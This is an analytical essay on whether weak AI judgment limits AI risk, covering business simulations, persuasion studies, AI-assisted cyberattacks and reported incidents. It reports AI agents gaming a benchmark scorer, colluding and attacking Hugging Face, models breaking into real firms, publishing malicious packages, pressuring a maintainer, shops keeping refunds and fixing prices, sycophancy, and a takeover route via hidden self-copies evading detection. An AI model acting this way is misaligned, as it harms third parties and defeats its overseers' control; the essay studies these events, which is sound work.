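Large parts of strategic work can be divided among agents. One can study the rival's accounts, another the new country's import rules, and a third can estimate demand for pumps. Companies and armies already divide the work this way. Choosing between plans is harder to divide because the parts of a plan affect one another. Suppose a plan has ten parts with three options each. If the parts are independent, trying 30 options is enough to find the best plan. If every part affects every other, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to consider. Real plans lie somewhere in between, but they have nothing like a test suite to show the agent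 working on prices that its discount has made the takeover unaffordable.

Revising a plan is also hard to divide among agents, because each agent may see only some of the small signs that an opponent has changed course. Better notes might solve this, and AI could improve quickly here. Still, success on large software projects is weak evidence that an AI could run a campaign against an opponent.

### From simulated customers to real ones

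Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested the vending business in the real world. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The model found suppliers, took requests and set prices, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees talked it into giving discount codes and free goods. When one employee questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it brought them back within days.

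Anthropic then gave the shop newer models and made other changes, including adding an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable and discounts fell by about 80%, although the experiment exposed serious flaws in how the agents worked without supervision. The real and simulated shops improved over roughly the same period. But it's unclear how much of the real shop's improvement came from better models, since Anthropic changed several things at once.

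A different group of customers did much more damage in a Wall Street Journal trial described by Futurism. An AI ran a kiosk in the newsroom, starting with $1,000 and supervised by another AI acting as chief executive. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The newer Opus 4.6 later did well in simulation, but the two results come from different models, so comparing them can't show how much a simulated score overstates real skill.

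Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in the same market, where they can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 had the best score when it ran its shop alone, but a $400 difference in one round is too little evidence to conclude that competition changes the ranking.

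How the models made their money is more informative. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then decided to keep the money, and that it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Opus 5 inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with other agents. Some of the simulated profit therefore came from conduct that a real market might have punished, because customers dispute charges, suppliers talk to each other and competition authorities fine companies that fix prices. Further training on the same score would reinforce this conduct. The conduct also shows that the models can find advantages nobody pointed out to them, which is part of what makes a strategist dangerous.

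This evidence suggests that simulated scores are a reasonable guide to which models are getting better at running a business, but a poor guide to how well any of them would run a real one. A better test would run the same model with the same tools in the simulation and in several real shops, then repeat this with later models. Even then, we would learn little about how the models would perform in a serious conflict. Simulated customers exploit only the weaknesses their designers thought of, and the office workers who persuaded an AI to part with its metal cubes were joking. A government or company that believed it was under attack would try much harder, and could also switch off the AI's computers.

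## Persuasion

An AI might persuade people not to switch off its computers. An AI that persuades well also needs less judgment of its own, because the people it wins over can supply money, access and advice. Persuasion looks like a fuzzy skill, since two campaign managers may disagree about which of two leaflets is better, and neither can say exactly why the winning one worked.

But a persuader doesn't need to know why a message works. A researcher can ask people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after they talk to an AI. A charity can count donations, a shop can count clicks, and a chatbot company can see who keeps talking. These scores arrive within minutes from thousands of people at once, so persuasion meets Wei's conditions of speed and scale far better than the pump maker's memo does.

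Persuasion does worse on noise and on Karpathy's requirement that an environment be resettable. People change their answers for many reasons, and a developer can't return someone to the opinion they held before a conversation, so a second argument has to be tried on someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's answers typically move by 20 points for unrelated reasons, and that one argument moves them two points more than another. By the usual standards, a researcher would need about 1,600 conversations for each argument to detect the difference. A chatbot could hold that many conversations far more easily than a canvasser could.

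### Training on changed minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each persuasive conversation, one of 19 language models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. AISI helped to run the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

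Bigger models were more persuasive, but ten times more training compute raised the effect by only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers took to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than they predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. They attribute that gap to post-training, although outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed.

The researchers' own post-training experiments are cleaner evidence. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then built a verifier by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the verifier picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to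 the persuasive effect of two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The smaller one went from about 6 points to 9, a gain of about half, and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The pump maker's developers could also train a second model to stand in for slow human scorers, but it would learn from consultants' opinions of a memo rather than from measured changes of mind, as this one did. The data were also cheap. At £12 an hour, the rate in a later experiment by some of the same researchers, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000.

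The same method added only 0.6 points to models that companies had already post-trained heavily. A rough formula suggests why. Picking the best of *k* replies raises the effect of a turn by about

$$\text{gain}\approx\rho\,s\,m_k$$

Here *s* is how much the replies vary in persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between the verifier's predictions and the real effects. *m_k* is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *k* draws from a bell curve typically lies, which is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. If a model writes 12 nearly identical replies, *s* is tiny and picking the best one adds little persuasiveness. The researchers suspect this happened with the companies' models. Full RL could push a model towards replies it rarely writes, so the experiment may understate what a company could get from the same data.

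Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, a 27% increase. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims from the conversations as accurate. Picking replies with the verifier lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to supply facts lowered it from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The training signal did not measure accuracy, so training did nothing to protect it. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, because a Llama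 model told to make things up was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to make many claims makes more inaccurate ones.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, typically for 14 minutes, and nobody told the other person whether they were talking to an AI.

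The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

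| Persuader | Points moved, compared with a control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap slightly. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

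Speed explains most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

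This counts against two of the premises. At human speed, AI was already about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so its skill in short arguments hardly seems to lag. The rest of its advantage came from volume, much as GPT-6 Astra could make up for any lack of taste on the Zero Energy network by trying more ideas.

The design may exaggerate the AI's lead, though. The chat software disabled copying and pasting, and humans couldn't type while they waited for a reply. In real campaigns, workers can paste in prepared answers, which could close part of the gap because speed drives the AI's lead. Canvassers who normally talk to people in person may also be more persuasive face to face than in text.

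In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised an extra 21p per person and the canvassers an extra 7p, so the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as high as 12p, which would make the AI less than twice as effective. The AI's lead of about 15p is much more certain, with a 95% interval of 11p to 18p.

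Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the Science study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

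### When users supply the score

A chatbot company doesn't need to pay people for scores, because its users supply them for free. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

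OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company unintentionally made a model more flattering. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the new signal probably made the problem worse.

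The account is an early assessment by the company responsible. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included more recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons. But part of the reward was users' approval, so the training favoured responses that users liked.

OpenAI's checks before launch had the same weakness as the training. The new version did well on standard tests, and users liked it in a small trial, but that trial also measured approval. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm this, so it went with the positive results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

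Flattery and persuasion are different skills, since a flatterer mostly agrees with what the user already thinks. In both cases, though, the person being influenced is also the verifier. When a coding model cheats on its tests, a programmer may later discover that the program doesn't work, but a thumbs-up from a user who enjoys flattery accurately records their approval and gives the developer no sign that anything went wrong.

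### From survey volunteers to people with power

The experiments measured modest average shifts, mostly in stated policy views, among consenting, paid participants after a short conversation with a stranger. A catastrophe might need lasting influence over particular people, such as an executive who decides whether an AI keeps running or an officer who controls a weapon. Nobody can hold 1,600 conversations with people in the same position as one defence minister. Each target provides only one outcome, which may come months later and depend on much besides the conversation.

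A developer could train on substitutes, for example by having a language model play the minister. As with the simulated shop, the score would measure how well the AI persuades a simulation. There is a small hint that well-informed targets are harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more. None of these people had anything at stake in the answer.

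An AI, or a person using one, might instead approach many people who could each do what it wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the approach. Reports are then five times as likely as successes, so the persuader has at most a one-in-six chance of succeeding before someone reports it, however many people it contacts. Approaching many people therefore works much better for selling things, where a refusal does no harm, than for a conspiracy.

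Small shifts across millions of people might change a close election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is much less than the shifts on policy, perhaps because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates. A campaign could also hold its conversations in the week before the vote, so that less of the effect would have faded by then. The main difficulty would be reaching people, since few voters will spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot unless somebody pays them.

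Long relationships could make AI more influential than these experiments suggest, and they are the hardest case to study. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain its effect or compound it. An official who consults the same assistant every day for a year might come to trust it as they would a colleague. User approval is a plentiful signal for training an AI to be likeable, and likeability probably helps an adviser gain influence. Lasting influence could therefore be easier to train than the shortage of powerful targets suggests, though there is little evidence for this.

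Persuasion could also mislead the people who score AI systems' work. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. The participants had no special knowledge, and an expert reviewer with time to check sources should do better. But a fuzzy task may have no source to check, so a persuasive model could earn high marks for weak work.

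### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track, alongside cyber, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion in April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It also omits persuasion from its list of dangers that need more research before OpenAI can track them.

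OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its harm or impossible to put right. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. It handles the risk by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of as a core risk.

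The decision is easier to defend for the persuasion that researchers have measured than for the kind that might contribute to a catastrophe. A shift of 13 points that mostly fades within ten months is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths. Under the framework, a risk is measurable only if tests closely track the potential for severe harm, and short conversations with volunteers don't show how well an AI could influence a head of state. But a company that formally tracks only what it can measure will tend to leave out dangers that are hard to verify, whether or not they are growing. OpenAI would have done better to move persuasion to its list of risks that need research, as it did with nuclear capabilities in the same revision.

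After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. The promise addresses that mistake, but it sets no level of persuasive skill at which a model would need stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

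## Human attackers who supply the missing judgment

An AI that persuades well could get people to supply the judgment it lacks, but a human attacker would supply it without being persuaded. Someone who wants to break into a ministry's network, and knows which ministry and why, can make the decisions and leave the labour to the AI. Premise 3 holds that human partners can't make up for an AI's missing judgment, and this is the most direct way it could fail.

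### Who already has the judgment

An attack divides roughly into judgment and execution. Judgment means deciding what to aim for, whom to attack, which risks are worth taking and when to stop. Execution includes searching for weak points, writing code, trying stolen passwords and sorting through the results. The division isn't fixed, because trial and error can replace small decisions, as it did on the Zero Energy network. People are left mostly with the decisions where a mistake does serious harm to the attack or takes a long time to notice.

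| Attacker | Judgment they already have | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies | Which secrets matter, what would provoke retaliation, when to withdraw | More operators |
| Criminal groups | Who will pay, how to sell what they steal | Better tools, more victims |
| Trained scientists | Which experiment to do next, what a failure means | Reading, data analysis, drafting |
| Lone novices | Little beyond the aim | Nearly everything, including judgment that AI supplies poorly |

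The lag in AI judgment matters most in the last row, since a novice and the AI lack the same thing.

### What a 10% human share allows

Amdahl's law, which earlier showed how judgment slows a project down, also gives the speed-up for an attacker with an AI. If people do a share *h* of the work at their old speed and the AI does the rest *a* times faster, the whole job goes

$$S=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{a}}$$

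times faster. With *h* at 10% and *a* at 100, *S* is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. A campaign that used to take a skilled person 100 hours now takes 10 hours of decisions and 54 minutes of AI work. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't push the speed-up past 10.

The human share therefore caps the speed-up, but the cap is a poor defence, because an operator who could attack 12 organisations a year can now attack about 110. Even if the AI worked no faster than a person and each campaign still took 100 hours, the operator would be busy for only 10 of them and could run ten campaigns at once. The cap depends heavily on the AI's share of the work, though. The speed-up is 4.8 if the AI does 80% and only 2 if it does half.

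### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example is an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, labelled GTG-1002, and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic describes it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, and connected it mostly to standard open-source hacking tools. They told the model that it was helping security firms with defensive tests. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful.

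Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials inside a network and decided which data to take.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, build an attack and explore the systems behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. At that ratio, one person could supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once. This estimate leaves out the work of choosing targets and building the framework, and it assumes that the attacks don't all need approval at the same time.

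The AI also slowed the operators down by often overstating its findings and sometimes making them up. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anyone can check a password in seconds, but judging whether a document is worth stealing requires knowledge of the subject. If checking the AI's claims added 5 hours to the 10 hours of decisions in the invented campaign, the speed-up would fall from 9.2 to 6.3.

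Outside experts doubted the account. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation a hybrid under human direction. She finds the 90% figure hard to accept and thinks existing software could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. The Stack quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could look for. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. It had claimed "thousands of requests per second" but meant thousands of requests, often several per second.

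We shouldn't rely on the 90% figure, since nobody outside Anthropic can check it and Anthropic sees only what passed through Claude. Sceptics mainly object that people did more of the work than Anthropic claims. If so, the speed-up was smaller, but the campaign is still an example of skilled people supplying what the AI lacked.

### Smaller teams

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. People still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results and reviewed what the AI found. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. More autonomy made attacks cheaper and more numerous, but not necessarily more serious.

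The teams had shrunk, however. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. Another group targeted about 50 organisations and used automated research to find unknown flaws in a major security product. Its members included two Chinese undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. These attackers weren't novices, but they weren't a state agency, and Anthropic thinks campaigns like theirs would recently have needed whole teams.

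A third operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, automated part of the work of avoiding detection. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, in effect using the product to verify their work.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An account holder's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The highest-risk users stood out by having AI work inside a victim's network and, in the extreme case of GTG-1002, by linking the stages of an attack so that the AI could carry on alone. Only 54 of the 832 used AI to move between computers inside a network.

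These results can't show that unskilled attackers do as much damage as skilled ones. The score measures how worrying the use of AI looked, and one of its three parts is how much the model contributed, which may raise the scores of people who couldn't have managed without it. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught.

### Putting judgment into software

A skilled person's judgment can also reach others through software. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. The user sets the limits of the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the program then breaks the job into verifiable objectives, and AI agents plan and carry them out. The developer had to know how an attack is usually organised, but users need to know much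 less.

Experts adopted ARTEX anyway. Microsoft found that Chinese and North Korean state groups had added it to their tools. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that one group used it to target more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, with a person giving instructions in Mandarin throughout. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to work inside nine of them. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost around $17 at the $1.19 per 100 million tokens that AISI paid to run DeepSeek V4-Pro. The attackers' model and prices may have differed.

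People with fewer resources used ARTEX too. CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind attacks on South Korean financial institutions. But Google's Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking.

ARTEX seems to supply judgment mainly where tests can replace it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework introduces no new techniques and does not hide its activity by default. In one campaign, a Chinese group produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins while guessing passwords for Microsoft accounts. The NCSC says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may do better. A novice who uses ARTEX unchanged will therefore be easy to notice, although the Chinese group still gained privileged access within three hours.

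### The attacks on governments

In late 2026, several governments reported attacks in which AI apparently played a part. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes the breach of a Canadian export permit system, which the foreign ministry discovered on 25 November. Canada didn't identify the attackers or say whether they had taken any information. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled an attack on the country's welfare and pensions department. The European Commission had been dealing with an AI-assisted attack since 22 October, and most of the applications it shut down were back by 19 November.

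The EU's cybersecurity service said the Commission's attackers had used ARTEX, but TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* notes that nobody had confirmed who they were. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using ARTEX* reports that unidentified attackers, who apparently also used ARTEX, stole data from the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. Copies of ARTEX are freely available, so its use in these cases is weak evidence that the state groups on Microsoft's list were responsible. Canada's statement did not link its own case to the European or British ones.

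These attacks show that AI-assisted hacking can disrupt governments. They are weak evidence about premise 3, because we don't know whether the attackers were experts or beginners, or how much they decided themselves.

### Scientists with their own laboratories

Anthropic described five biology cases in its September 2026 report. All involved working scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its services. They had reached Claude by disguising their location or through resellers. Two cases concerned research that could make a virus more dangerous, one concerned how poxviruses evade the immune system, and two concerned toxins. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and all five projects could have had medical uses. It banned the accounts, but in the two toxin cases it cited its location rules as the reason. Its biology filter had let most of the work through by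 design.

The help varied by case. In one virus case, a filter blocked the requests, though the platform that sent them later routed such requests to other companies' models. In another, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters confined the work to weaker models, and Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical. In the poxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The stated goal was to weaken the virus. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of use linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

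Scientists like these have the training that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked, and can judge an AI's suggestion for the next experiment, so the AI's weak judgment slows them little, if at all. Laboratory work limits them more. In an invented example, a project takes 30 months, 6 of them spent on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI does those parts 100 times faster, the project still takes just over 24 months, a speed-up of 1.25 times, compared with 9.2 times for the hacker. A scientist also can't run ten projects at once without more staff and laboratory space. Slow experiments therefore protect against trained people as well as novices, whether or not AI's judgment improves.

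### Are novices the real danger?

Someone who believes in premise 3 could accept all this and still argue that it matters little. Skilled attackers are few, and states fear retaliation while criminals fear prison. Both could do serious harm before AI, so AI adds little to what they can do. Most of the extra risk would then come from the many people who might want to cause harm but don't know how, and the judgment gap holds them back.

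The small number of experts is less reassuring if AI lets each of them do much more. If 1,000 skilled attackers each run one campaign a year and AI lets each run nine, that adds 8,000 campaigns, as many as 8,000 novices would add by running one each. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, and the governments attacked in late 2026 hadn't publicly named anyone. Bans deter even less, since the operator of the platform in the first virus case was back within days. "Already capable" describes a state agency much better than it describes one activist or a few students, who had some judgment but lacked a team.

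It's also doubtful that the gap holds novices back much in cyber. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. The argument is stronger for biological weapons, which ordinary people still can't easily make, according to experts in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. But they are held back partly by a lack of equipment, materials and the manual skill discussed earlier, which better AI judgment wouldn't supply.

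The best part of the argument is that most skilled hackers want money or secrets, and very few trained biologists want to kill millions of people. These motives protect against catastrophe, probably more than the lag does, but that protection doesn't depend on the lag. AI becomes useful to the few skilled people who do want a catastrophe as soon as it can do the execution. In the earlier model, these are the attackers who already have 6 of the 8 units of judgment.

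AISI's Zero Energy test doesn't show how much such people gain, because it measured the models working alone. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed the test, so a human partner could have improved only its speed or stealth. A better test would have professional testers and beginners attack a network defended by a live security team, with half of each group using the model. If beginners with AI did nearly as well as professionals with AI, beginners' lack of judgment would be giving defenders very little protection. If the professionals did far better, that lack would still be holding beginners back. Comparing professionals with and without AI would show how much it adds for people who already have the judgment.

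## AI strong at checkable skills and weak at judgment, acting alone

If no person directs the attack, the AI has to supply the judgment itself or manage without it. The system in this scenario is far better than any human at writing software, breaking into networks and proving theorems, but worse than a competent professional at choosing goals, understanding opponents and revising plans. It runs as thousands of copies, and nobody has asked it to hurt anyone. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest cyber range on every attempt, already partly fits this profile.

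Such a system could do harm without wanting power. RL rewards high scores, and the easiest way to get one may be to break into someone else's computers. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes literally. An AI that wanted lasting control would be more dangerous, but it would also need much more judgment.

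### Why poor judgment might stop it

An AI that tries to seize and keep power has to deal with people who can cut off its computers, change passwords, warn each other and call in the army. It can't rehearse against them safely, because no simulation reproduces how a government behaves under attack, and a failed real attempt alerts everyone. Slow and scarce feedback also makes this kind of planning hard to train.

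Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI must make 20 correct decisions to take power, and that a single wrong decision exposes it. If it gets each decision right 80% of the time, its chance of success is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 95%, its chance rises to about 36%. In this example, poor judgment is a strong barrier, but a moderate improvement removes much of it.

### Why it might not

Disruption tolerates much more failure. If one attempt in a hundred to disable a company's systems works, and failed attempts have no consequences, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success. The AI can tell at once whether an attempt worked, and it doesn't need to plan for what happens afterward. But copies of one model share blind spots, so attempts by 500 copies may amount to only a few independent ones.

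The AI might also be able to start a takeover with little judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, describes a route that begins inside an AI company. Agents secretly keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers and compromise the systems meant to detect them. The company keeps buying chips and training better models, which the hidden copies recruit. Eventually the AIs control the company, and governments and armies may depend on them. The first stage is mostly hacking, and newer models could supply the judgment by the time the AIs have to outmanoeuvre a government.

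Cotra wrote in August that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first stage within six months. She added that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. That is an impression, and the remaining part includes the steps where feedback is slowest. The hidden copies would also face the alignment problem with their own successors, though they might find it easier than we do, because the agents in the July attack cooperated with very little persuasion.

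### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark described earlier. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many had received tasks that a fault in the benchmark made impossible to solve as intended. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

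METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), said the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but they had worked out how to produce those within hours. They had also read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

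The agents' assumption was reasonable, but they couldn't easily test it because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Some set up devices to send back information after they had stopped running. The group was very good at problems where it could see what worked, but it spent days on an elaborate solution to a problem that didn't exist. Having 1,200 agents didn't help much because they all shared the same mistaken assumption.

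The attack took a lot of organisation. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the group developed conventions for claiming and vetoing jobs. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But the attack was opportunistic. Agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, and over 90% of those already established on the message board soon joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was out of bounds. METR's account contains little sign that the agents had planned for people responding, and when their access stopped working, some decided to wait for it to return.

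Most of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked the others out the next day. Neither event shows that the agents' poor judgment would otherwise have defeated them.

OpenAI's response is more worrying. In early July, before the attack, the agents caused an outage in the system they were using to communicate. OpenAI investigated, wiped the messages and restarted the experiments, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several other warnings. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity within its own systems until 19 July, when agents had already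 gained administrator access to some of them. The argument that an AI gets few attempts assumes that people notice the failed ones and act on them, but OpenAI gave the agents another try.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. A few days later, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test that deliberately allowed internet access. The table covers Anthropic's three incidents and the most serious one at AISI.

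| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The model recognised that the company was real but didn't stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | The package registry's security removed it after about an hour |
| An Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | The model concluded that the company was real and stopped |
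| Claude Mythos 5, tested by AISI | Tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press its maintainer to accept | The maintainer refused, and the run later ran out of time |

The first three incidents took little planning, and the break-ins relied on basic techniques. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident from January, which the company found only in August. The models weren't hiding their activity, which went undetected because nobody was looking for it.

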